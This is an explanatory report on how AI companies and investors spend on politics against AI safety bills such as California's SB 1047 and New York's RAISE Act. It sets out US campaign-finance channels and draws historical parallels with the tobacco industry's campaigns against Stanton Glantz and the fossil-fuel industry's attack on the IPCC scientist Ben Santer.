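# Industry political spending against AI safety bills and the lawmakers who sponsor them

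## AI safety bills and the legal ways to spend money on politics

An AI safety bill requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to test them, publish safety plans, report incidents or answer for severe harm. Some prominent AI researchers, academics and technology workers have backed such bills to guard against catastrophe. Most of the companies the bills would regulate have been wary of them. When California's legislature considered a far-reaching bill in 2024, OpenAI and most other developers within its scope had major reservations, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They expected the bill to slow innovation, and they thought developers who release a model openly would find it very hard to comply once the model was public. AI companies and their investors now also give heavily to politics. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign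 Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money, puts the industry's political donations ahead of the November 2026 elections at more than $180 million. That total includes donations from opposing sides: Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose network wants light regulation, and the AI company Anthropic, which has funded a rival network that wants stronger safeguards.

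Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored (in California's term, "authored") SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down fully, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation did harm or put public safety at imminent risk, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Wiener's narrower follow-up bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies more on disclosure.

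New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) records that it became law, after amendments, on 19 December 2025. The version the legislature passed that June, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), kept California's computing and cost thresholds, published protocol and 72-hour deadline, but had no yearly audit or shutdown clause. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

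### Lobbying and direct contributions

Lobbying means paying people to persuade officials about a bill or rule. Any company may lobby, and the law doesn't limit how much it spends. In California, a company that employs lobbyists files a quarterly report giving its total spending and the bills it worked on. Federal reports are also quarterly, and neither report shows how much was spent on each bill. *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, an analysis by the non-profit newsroom CalMatters, found that Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying the state in 2025, far more than in any year since it began lobbying there in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models these bills most directly concern, reported a little over $155,000 and $200,000, respectively. These totals can understate a company's lobbying because companies also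 work through trade associations that report under their own names.

Federal law limits direct contributions, which go into a candidate's own campaign account. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, publishes the limits every two years. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual may give a candidate for Congress or president $3,500 per election. A primary and a general election count separately, so one person may give up to $7,000 across both. A political action committee (PAC) that supports several candidates may give $5,000 per election. A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may set up a PAC that its managers and shareholders pay into. Campaigns must name everyone who gives more than $200.

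State rules differ, and California lets companies give directly to candidates. In August 2025, Meta gave 20 sitting legislators from both parties up to $5,900 each, the state's limit for one election. It gave the California Democratic Party $150,000 at the same time.

### Independent expenditures and super PACs

Much more money is spent outside the campaigns. The FEC (2010) defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that expressly urges people to elect or defeat an identified candidate, made neither in concert with the candidate or party nor at their request. Individuals, companies, unions and associations may all spend unlimited amounts this way, but they must report it.

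Companies have that freedom because of *Citizens United v. FEC*, which the Supreme Court decided on 21 January 2010. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton, then a senator running for president, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their general funds for that. According to the FEC's summary, the Court reasoned that a ban on corporate election spending is a ban on speech, so the government needs a compelling reason for it. Preventing corruption would be such a reason, but the Court found that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". It therefore struck down the ban, but left in place the separate ban on corporate gifts to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules for spenders.

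That ruling let companies buy advertisements themselves, but it left open whether many donors could pool unlimited sums in one group that buys them. A group that raised or spent more than $1,000 a year on federal elections counted as a political committee, and no individual could give it more than $5,000 a year. SpeechNow.org, an association that planned to make only independent expenditures, challenged the limit, and on 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favor. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. They upheld the requirements to register and report. *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* concerned gifts from individuals, but that July the FEC applied the same reasoning to companies and unions in Advisory Opinion 2010-11.

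The result was the super PAC. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, such a committee may take unlimited money from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs, but may not give any of it to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Individual donors must be citizens or green card holders, as Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026) explains, and federal contractors may not donate.

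Super PACs have to disclose their spending sooner than their donors. According to MultiState, a government-relations firm, they must report outlays of $10,000 or more within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, they must report outlays of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Donors' names appear in periodic reports, so a donation made in the final weeks of a campaign can stay undisclosed until after the vote.

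Both rulings still stand, and the AI networks raised their money for 2026 under the rules of 2010. Courts have since loosened the limits on political spending further. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports the Court's view that the only corruption that can justify a limit is a contribution in exchange for an official act. The decision does not let super PACs coordinate with candidates, according to the law firm Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*. Maine has challenged the reasoning in *SpeechNow* by capping gifts to super PACs. Miller (2026), in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*, described the July hearing on that cap in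 Boston.

### Non-profits, issue advertising and gifts to charity

A 501(c)(4) group is named after the section of the tax code that exempts "social welfare" organisations. It may spend money on politics as long as politics is not its main purpose. It may accept any amount from anyone, and it generally does not have to tell the public who its donors are. When it buys an advertisement for or against a candidate, it reports the purchase, but the report usually does not name the original donors. When it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the group as the donor, not the people who funded the group. Critics call political money from undisclosed donors "dark money".

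An issue advertisement may praise a policy, attack a bill, or tell viewers to call a politician about it, but it does not ask for a vote. Its sponsor may spend without limit. Federal law requires disclosure only for advertisements that run on broadcast, cable or satellite, refer to a federal candidate, and appear within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Anyone who spends more than $10,000 a year on such advertisements must file a statement with the FEC that names certain contributors. The requirement does not cover online advertisements. It also does not cover advertisements about state legislators who are not running for federal office, so disclosure of a campaign against a state AI bill depends on state law.

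California also allows behested payments, which are donations that a company makes to a charity or public cause at an official's request. The law sets no maximum, but the official must publicly disclose payments of $5,000 or more from one source in a year. CalMatters counted 34 such payments by Meta in 2025, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties. Newsom's spokesman said the payments do not influence state decisions. Google made one payment, of $10,000, at Wiener's request in the same year that he was carrying SB 53. The sum is trivial for Google, and nothing in the record ties it to the bill, but it shows that sponsors of AI safety bills can also ask the industry to fund causes they favour.

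### What the records can and cannot show

A lobbying total does not show what a company spent on any one bill. The clearest case is Google's $10 million in California in 2024, which CalMatters describes as money spent to defeat both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism that would have cost Google directly. The filings do not show how much of it went against SB 1047, so quoting the whole sum as spending against AI safety overstates what they establish.

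CalMatters put the technology industry's political spending in California in 2025 at more than $39 million, roughly level with oil and gas. That figure includes spending by cryptocurrency companies, $20 million that Meta moved into its own new committee to support candidates who favour fewer AI rules, and $10 million that Meta and Google gave to another committee, California Leads, which still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year. Much of the $39 million was therefore held in reserve for later elections. Jim Ross, who has been a campaign consultant in the state for 30 years, told CalMatters that it was not a huge amount by the standards of statewide politics.

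Federal election filings show which candidate a group spent money to support or oppose, but not why. The form explained in the FEC's *24-hour reports* asks for the payee, the date, the amount and the candidate. It also has a line for "purpose", which the FEC's example fills in with "Television Advertisement". A super PAC that attacks a legislator for writing an AI bill and one that attacks the same legislator over taxes could therefore file identical forms. The committee also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that it acted independently of the candidate. Evidence of motive has to come from donors' public statements, the choice of targets and the advertisements themselves, though a group may choose whatever message wins votes and leave out its real grievance.

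### Three aims of political spending

Money in any of these channels can serve quite different ends, and proof of one is not proof of another.

The most familiar aim of political spending is to soften a bill, stop it in committee or secure a veto, usually through lobbying. Useful evidence of its influence comes from documents such as a company's letters, successive drafts of the bill and the governor's stated reasons. Even if a company got nearly what it asked for, its lobbying may not have been the cause, because universities, start-ups or other legislators may have asked for the same thing.

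Groups can also spend money to change who holds office. Election results give some measure of this spending's effect, but they can overstate it. A super PAC that backs candidates who were going to win anyway will end the year with an impressive record without having influenced the outcome. Competitive races, meaning those that independent raters thought either side could win, are a better test, though a win in one still does not show that the money decided it.

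Frightening other lawmakers is the hardest aim to detect, because it can succeed without an election victory or even an advertisement. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told CalMatters that big spending has a chilling effect on legislators who have not yet been attacked, saying "they see that war chest and they worry". This is plausible, but Bracy is a party to the dispute and the article names no lawmaker who held back. A legislator's decision not to write a bill does not appear in any filing, so the evidence has to come from donors who announce that they mean to make an example of someone, legislators who admit to second thoughts, or bills that are narrowed or dropped after a threat. If legislators who know about the money keep sponsoring and passing AI safety bills, either the threat did not frighten them much or they had stronger reasons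 to continue.

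## How tobacco companies spent against scientists and officials

### The Frank Statement and the companies' files

American cigarette makers began to organise against research on smoking in December 1953, after two studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* describes a meeting of the chief executives of all but one of the major companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and had a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, run it. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the firm housed the committee one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

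On 4 January 1954, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee introduced itself with *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. Its sponsors, fourteen companies and trade associations, said that authorities disagreed about what caused lung cancer, that there was no proof cigarettes were one of the causes, and that the sponsors believed their products did not injure health. They accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research, with a scientist of high standing in charge and a board of advisers who had no stake in the industry.

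Some of the companies' own scientists saw evidence linking smoking to cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. About a decade later his colleague Alan Rodgman called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and noted that the research department had left much of its data on cancer-causing compounds unpublished. Executives may have been more sincere at the start, since one industry lawyer recalled that many industry officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false. But in 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

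These memos became public through a leak and a series of lawsuits. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) dates the first release to 1994, when someone leaked a few thousand secret documents to a tobacco control researcher. Millions more followed under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which ended lawsuits by 46 states. The agreement also dissolved the Tobacco Institute and the research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research.

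The federal government brought its own case under the racketeering law. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the trial judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. She held that scientists had reached no consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so the advertisement's point about disagreement had some basis. She found fraud in the companies' joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease that they recognised in their internal documents. An appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2009. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*, count 145 acts of racketeering in the ruling and note that the companies did not begin publishing the corrections she ordered until November 2017.

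Unlike election filings, the tobacco files often give a company's reasons for spending money.

### The campaign against Stanton Glantz

The files are especially detailed on Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studied second-hand smoke and later the industry's political giving. In *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, Landman and Glantz (2009) reconstructed the campaign against him from about 500 industry documents. They acknowledge that the paper is open to accusations of bias because Glantz was both the campaign's target and an author. Glantz also has critics outside the companies. Enstrom, a fellow scientist, describes him in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* as a long-time anti-smoking activist who attacked Enstrom unfairly. The most reliable parts of the account are those based on the companies' own invoices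 and memos.

In May 1990 Glantz and his co-author William Parmley told a conference that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 non-smokers a year, including 37,000 through heart disease. The *New York Times* gave the research a full page. The Tobacco Institute sent the paper a letter of complaint, and when the *Times* did not print it, several members of the Institute's secret "Scientific Witness Program" wrote in to protest without mentioning their membership. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the heart disease figure in a draft, Representative Thomas Bliley of Virginia, an ally of the industry, called the claim "outlandish". The agency backed away from the figure and never published the document.

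After the journal *Circulation* published the research in 1991, the industry paid consultants to criticise it. Joseph Wu, a biochemist, faxed three drafts of a letter to an industry law firm for suggestions, then submitted it without disclosing that he was a consultant. *Circulation* rejected the letter, but the Tobacco Institute paid him $3,867. Larry Holcomb, another consultant, billed $3,825 for his response, at $225 an hour. The industry had generated all three critical letters that the journal printed, and only one disclosed the connection. The statistician Nathan Mantel offered Philip Morris a rebuttal for about $60,000, but the company declined for budgetary reasons.

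The dispute moved from Glantz's science to his funding in 1994, when he won a three-year, $598,686 grant from the National Cancer Institute (NCI) to study how state and local advocacy affected tobacco policy. One of the study's five parts would track the industry's contributions to state legislators and compare them with their actions on tobacco. Philip Morris staff then drafted "Action Plan: Scientists", which named only one researcher, Glantz. They proposed advertisements to embarrass scientists, letters to their deans, and approaches to friendly members of the congressional committees that control agency budgets. With Republicans about to control both chambers, the drafters wanted health agencies to learn that "funding sloppy tobacco research is no longer 'cost-free'". They wanted other groups to deliver the message because they worried about drawing attention to tobacco in Congress.

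In February 1995 a researcher for the American Smokers Alliance circulated a report calling Glantz's grant a witch hunt. Philip Morris had spent $10,000 to bring 40 smokers to the alliance's first meeting, and gave it at least $35,000 in 1994 and 1995. On 14 March the "130/10 Club" ran an advertisement in the *Washington Times* that attacked Glantz and asked readers to clip it and send it to their member of Congress. The club's members were supposedly citizens who each gave $10 a month, and the alliance's president ran it. Philip Morris denied any involvement to *USA Today*. In July a public television programme, *Technopolitics*, devoted its half hour to the grant. Philip Morris had given $630,000 to the station behind the programme between 1993 and 1995.

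The main threat to Glantz's grant came through the budget. In July 1995 the House Appropriations Committee wrote in a report that research on tobacco contributions and state legislators' votes did not belong at NCI. Only Glantz's grant fitted that description. Such reports are not law, but agencies seldom defy the committee that writes their next budget. The House passed the spending bill on 4 August, and the Tobacco Institute's legislative affairs manager told R.J. Reynolds the same day that the accompanying report withheld further money from Glantz. About a week later, staff at Philip Morris's Washington office asked who could be the industry's "horse in the Senate" to push "what we got in the House". The companies also set up a joint working group on appropriations that included lobbyists and lawyers.

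Landman and Glantz compare the action plan with these events and conclude that Philip Morris carried it out. Their comparison includes critical letters from 1991 and 1992, before the plan existed, so those letters show only that the industry already worked this way. The evidence about Congress is much better, because company staff described the manoeuvre in writing while it was going on.

Glantz had learned of the House move just before the vote from a staff member whose sister was an intern on Capitol Hill, and he alerted colleagues. In October, 29 prominent physicians and academics, including former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, defended him in a *New York Times* advertisement. John Seffrin, president of the American Cancer Society, organised pressure in the home district of John Porter, the Illinois Republican who chaired the subcommittee. At a hearing in April 1996, the director of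 NCI offered a compromise. The institute had stopped funding the part of the grant on campaign contributions and had moved that money to the other parts. Glantz kept the full sum, but the industry had ended federal funding for the one line of his research that concerned its own political spending. The cancer society gave him $74,000 to finish that work.

The attacks resumed in 1997 over a different study, in which Glantz and a colleague had found that smoking bans did not reduce restaurant sales. The National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm had created for Philip Morris, paid an economist $10,000 for a critique. The alliance's president sent complaints to the University of California and to the journal that had published the study. The journal's editor had the critique reviewed and rejected it scornfully, although Glantz and his colleague published minor corrections that left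 their conclusions unchanged. The alliance also asked the federal workplace safety agency to cancel a consulting contract with Glantz, but the agency kept it. The alliance's president then recruited members for a new group, Californians for Scientific Integrity, which sued the university that July, alleging scientific misconduct. A court dismissed the case in November and the appeals failed, but university staff had spent a lot of time on depositions and court filings.

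Glantz kept his post, his contract and most of his grant, largely because his university and a famous charity supported him. A scientist at a smaller institution might not have had that support. Landman and Glantz argue that such attacks could deter other researchers. That seems likely, but they name no one who gave up a project.

### Contributions and votes

The House committee wanted NCI to avoid the question of whether tobacco money changes how legislators vote. *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?* (Monardi and Glantz, 1998) compared contributions to state legislators with a score for each legislator's position on tobacco control, based on a survey of people who worked on tobacco issues in the states. Legislators who received more money tended to be friendlier to the industry, even after allowing for party, membership of the majority and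 leadership posts. In California the link also held after allowing for constituents' attitudes.

Their method tried to deal with an obvious difficulty. Money may move a legislator's position, but a legislator's position may also attract money. In outline, there are two equations:

position = *a* × money + other influences

money = *b* × position + other influences

Comparing contributions with legislators' positions mixes the donor's influence with the donor's preference for legislators who already agree. Monardi and Glantz estimated the two effects together and found that contributions influenced legislators' positions and also depended on them. Separating the effects requires a factor that changes how much money a legislator gets without otherwise changing the legislator's position, and such factors are hard to find. The scores used to measure those positions may also be biased, because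 the people surveyed may have known who took tobacco money and scored them lower for it.

*Where there's smoke there's money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004) compared the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills between 1997 and 2000 with the money each member received from 17 tobacco PACs between 1993 and 2000. The contributions totalled $6,827,763, or $12,956 per member. Republicans voted the industry's way 73 per cent of the time and Democrats 23 per cent. The link between money and votes remained after the researchers controlled for party, home state and the amount of tobacco farming there. Each additional $10,000 was associated with a 9.8 per cent higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and 3.5 per cent among Republicans. Luke and Krauss interpret this as influence, but they counted contributions through the end of the voting period, so some of the money probably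 reached members after the votes were cast.

Comparisons that don't adjust for party or ideology show larger differences. One such comparison covers a June 2000 House vote on whether to cut off money for the federal lawsuit against the tobacco companies. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between House Votes on Tobacco Lawsuit* (2000) reported that the 183 members who voted to cut off the money had received an average of $10,715 in tobacco contributions over two election cycles, nearly seven times the average for the 215 who voted to keep it.

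According to *Tobacco Company Campaign Contributions and Congressional Support*, sponsors of one anti-tobacco bill in Congress received an average of $2,114 from tobacco PACs, compared with $12,048 for members who did not sponsor it. This correlation does not show that receiving less tobacco money led members to sponsor the bill. More likely, companies saw no point in giving to people who already opposed them. Much of the money that went to allies may likewise reflect positions they already held. A pro-business Republican from North Carolina would probably have voted with the industry without any contributions, but the industry would still have wanted to keep that Republican in office.

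Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, tested whether politicians voted differently in their last term before retiring, when they no longer needed contributions. Their voting changed little, which suggests that donors mostly support people who already agree with them. Wright (2004), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980-2000*, studied two decades of votes and contradicted Luke and Krauss. He found that members' views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than its contributions did. The money had a sporadic and limited effect on taxes and regulation, and showed influence only on farm issues. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argue that contributions in general are a form of political participation and not an attempt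 to buy policy.

The correlation between donations and votes is solid, but the size of any effect on votes is in doubt. An industry might also want things other than recorded votes. The provision against Glantz was in a committee report attached to a huge spending bill, so a study of votes on tobacco bills could easily miss it. All this research also concerns donations to candidates, which go mainly to friendly ones, so it provides little evidence about money spent to remove an opponent.

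### Mike Synar's defeat

Mike Synar, a Democrat from rural north-eastern Oklahoma, was one of the tobacco industry's most persistent opponents in Congress. The JFK Library's *Michael Synar* lists his bills to restrict tobacco advertising and to have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco, and the law he won requiring warning labels on smokeless tobacco. On 20 September 1994, after eight terms, he lost a Democratic primary runoff to Virgil Cooper, a 71-year-old retired school principal who had never held office.

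Synar had enemies besides the tobacco companies, which complicates the claim that tobacco money defeated him. He wanted ranchers to pay market rates for grazing on federal land, he fought energy companies over subsidies, and he voted for President Clinton's ban on assault weapons in a district full of gun owners. The gun lobby's role is the best documented. NPR's *How the NRA Uses Its Political Clout* (2017) reports that the National Rifle Association had backed Synar in 1980 but was working to defeat him by 1994. At a memorial service for Synar in Washington, Clinton blamed his own election as president for Synar's vote on the ban. Ranchers also cheered his defeat. A Sierra Club official in Oklahoma told High Country News that a term-limits measure on the same ballot had brought out voters who wanted long-serving politicians gone.

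Synar was vulnerable even without outside opponents. In its account of the race, the Los Angeles Times' *Mr. Cooper May Go to Washington* (1994) attributed the upset largely to constituents who thought Synar too liberal and out of touch, and did not mention tobacco. Synar had a history of close races, and told reporters that the vote was a referendum on himself and not on Clinton. In November a Republican, Tom Coburn, won the seat, which Democrats had held for more than 70 years.

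Synar lost by 47,798 votes to 45,189, as The Harvard Crimson's *Primaries Close* reported, so he would have won if 1,305 voters had switched sides. With a margin that thin, almost any of these causes could have been decisive, but no one can show that a particular one was. Cooper said he spent just $16,900 on the runoff, but that doesn't prove money was unimportant, because the figure leaves out anything independent groups spent against Synar. Tobacco companies had an obvious reason to want Synar gone, and the JFK Library counts them among the powerful interests he had taken on. Its account gives no figure for what they spent against him and no evidence that they changed the result. The gun lobby's opposition and voters' weariness with Synar are more plausible explanations for his defeat.

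### The advertisements against the McCain bill

In 1998 the tobacco companies campaigned against a bill but did not target its sponsor's career. The year before, they had agreed with state attorneys general to pay an estimated $368 billion over 25 years. *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking* explains that the deal depended on an act of Congress that would limit the companies' legal liability and give the FDA authority over cigarettes. John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a tougher version with weaker protection from lawsuits. It would have cost the companies about $516 billion and added $1.10 to the price of a pack over five years. His committee approved it 19 to 1 on 1 April 1998.

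A week later the companies abandoned the negotiations. Over the next two months they ran a national advertising campaign, most of it on television and radio. Its cost is usually estimated at about $40 million, because federal law did not then require anyone to report spending on issue advertisements. The advertisements attacked the bill rather than defending smoking. They called it a huge tax increase on working people that would feed big government and create a black market in cigarettes.

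On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate on the bill, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill died the same day. The industry clearly spent against this bill, and the vote was close enough for its advertisements to have mattered. But many conservative senators would have opposed a large cigarette tax anyway. Amendments had also added tax cuts and anti-drug programmes to the bill and removed the liability limits that gave the companies a reason to accept it. Some public health advocates had disliked the bill too, because they opposed those limits. The advertisements gave wavering senators a popular reason to vote no, but it is impossible to know how many of them needed one.

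McCain suffered no visible harm and easily won re-election that November. The companies benefited from the bill's defeat. That month they signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which cost them about $206 billion over 25 years and left them free of FDA regulation.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco unless Congress granted it. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, had by then begun to break with its rivals. It came out in favour of FDA regulation, negotiated the details with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and spent years lobbying for a bill. President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009. The act let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, review new ones before sale and restrict their marketing, but did not let it ban cigarettes or remove all the nicotine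 from them. Philip Morris had helped to pass a version of what Synar had proposed before his defeat in 1994.

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the largest companies after Philip Morris, opposed the law. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the main brand of Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the country. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from a famous one, and a review of every new product slows down challengers. A large company can also spread the cost of lawyers and laboratories over more packs. Opponents of AI safety bills now make much the same complaint about Anthropic's support for those bills.

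The rivals also had a commercial interest in the argument. Philip Morris said it wanted clear and predictable rules, though it could also have wanted to stay ahead of them. The complaint about market share may well have been right, but that would not show the law was bad for health. Most of the large public health groups had wanted FDA regulation for years, and they supported the bill knowing that Philip Morris did too.

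## How fossil-fuel companies spent against climate science and climate bills

### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies that produce or burn fossil fuels began to organise against limits on carbon emissions in 1989. The year before, the NASA scientist James Hansen had warned Congress about global warming, and the United Nations had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. In June 1989, sixteen organisations formed the Global Climate Coalition inside the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax filings, testimony, press reports and interviews.

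On average, electric utilities made up about 22 per cent of the coalition's members, coal, steel and rail companies together about the same, and oil and gas companies 15 per cent. But the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, belonged from the start and represented all the major oil companies. Members' dues funded everything and ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company in 1994. The coalition's tax records start that year and show total spending of $8.3 million, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. The tobacco companies spent several times that total on advertisements against the McCain bill alone.

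By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was too uncertain, cutting emissions would damage the economy, and poorer countries would have to accept limits too. In 1993 it hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had developed the attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides.

### The charge against Ben Santer

The first argument became harder to defend at the end of 1995, when the IPCC's second assessment found "a discernible human influence on global climate". American policy at the time allowed only voluntary targets, which officials justified by citing scientific uncertainty. The finding was based on Chapter 8, whose lead author was Ben Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

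Governments accepted Chapter 8 at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, and Santer revised it in early December. The coalition compared an October draft with the published text and wrote a nine-page analysis called "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'". In *Revisions to Chapter 8*, Santer (1996) told his fellow authors that the analysis went out widely to the press. *Energy Daily* repeated the allegations on 22 May 1996, and the *Washington Times* ran an editorial two days later. The coalition also sent a memo to Congress and the White House, according to *Hot Politics*, a sympathetic account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group.

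The best-known version appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 12 June. In *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, Frederick Seitz (1996), a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, accused the chapter's authors of deleting expressions of doubt after the reviewers had finished. He called it the most disturbing corruption of peer review he had ever witnessed. Seitz had not attended the IPCC meetings and did not contact Santer before publishing. The coalition's chairman, William O'Keefe, wrote to Santer and the United Nations asking for a new edition of the chapter. His letters are in Climate Files' *1996 GCC "The IPCC*.

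The coalition paid for its part in this with members' dues. Brulle says it is unclear whether the coalition paid any of the outside scientists who took up the charge.

Santer and some 40 other IPCC scientists and officials replied in a letter that the panel's rules required authors to respond to reviewers' comments, including those made in Madrid. The co-chairman of the working group had authorised the changes, and the American government had asked in its own review for the text to be revised after the meeting. Santer had also cut a "Concluding Summary" because no other chapter had one. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, called the allegations "completely unjustified", and the American Meteorological Society also defended Santer.

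*The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) is the fullest examination of the dispute. Stephen Schneider was hardly neutral, since he had taken part in the assessment and signed Santer's letter. Even so, he and Edwards concede that the IPCC's written rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after a chapter had been accepted. The coalition used this gap to allege fraud, but none of the 96 countries represented in Madrid took up the complaint, which suggests that the governments had expected revisions. *Nature* judged the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, though it thought the edits might have subtly shifted the chapter towards the report's conclusions.

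Brulle reports that the coalition's own scientists sent it a private memo in December 1995 that rejected virtually all the arguments of the climate sceptics it was promoting. The tobacco companies' files show the same gap between private advice and public statements.

The attack did not achieve its aim. In July 1996 governments meeting in Geneva endorsed the assessment, and the United States announced it would now support a binding target. BP left the coalition that October. But Santer spent most of his summer answering the charges, which he said had kept him from his research.

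### The Kyoto treaty and the 1998 plan

The coalition did better with the other two arguments. As negotiators prepared for a climate conference in Kyoto, it held weekly meetings with members of Congress and worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on a measure opposing any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate passed the measure 95 to 0 in July 1997. Two months later, the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million publicity campaign with the theme "It's not global and it won't work". The campaign came too late to influence the vote, and the unanimous result suggests that many senators needed little persuading.

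The Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December anyway, but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in March 2001. White House staff wrote in talking points for a meeting with the coalition that June that Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". Officials tend to flatter their visitors, so this may overstate the coalition's influence, but few lobbying campaigns have such direct written acknowledgement.

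Between those events, some in the industry wanted to dispute the science again. In April 1998 Joe Walker, a public relations man at the API, circulated a draft plan after a workshop with about a dozen others. They included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, a large electric utility, as well as people from conservative policy groups. According to the draft, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), industry had "ceded the science" and argued only about cost, which made the United States look selfish. In a poll of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58 per cent said they would be more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change.

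The drafters wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and when these doubts became conventional wisdom. They wanted to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, at a cost of $600,000 for media work, plus advertising. A new data centre would cost $5 million over at least two years, and outreach to officials and schools another $300,000. They planned to measure progress by counting, among other things, radio appearances and the teachers and pupils they had reached.

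The plan shows what its drafters wanted to do, but not that anyone paid for it. An environmental group obtained it and gave it to the *New York Times*, whose front-page story is reprinted in the Congressional Record as *Industrial Group Plans to Battle Climate Treaty* (1998). Walker told the paper that the plan was "very, very tentative" and that nobody had yet asked executives for money. Chevron and Southern acknowledged attending the meetings. The environmental group's head expected the leak to ruin the fundraising. In the House the next day, Representative George Miller of California compared the plan to the tobacco companies' efforts to undermine cancer research, which had similar aims but are also documented by invoices.

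### Allied donors and a state attorney general

Accounts of the fossil-fuel campaign often combine company spending with money from wealthy conservatives. The usual example is Charles and David Koch, who owned most of Koch Industries, a private oil and chemicals company. Facing South's *NC lawmakers embrace Koch-backed pledge against climate action* (2013) cites an estimate that they spent $134 million over five years on campaign contributions, lobbying, non-profits and other political work. The Kochs had a business interest in defeating carbon limits, but they also held libertarian views on taxes, health care and many other issues, and the estimate covers their spending on all of them.

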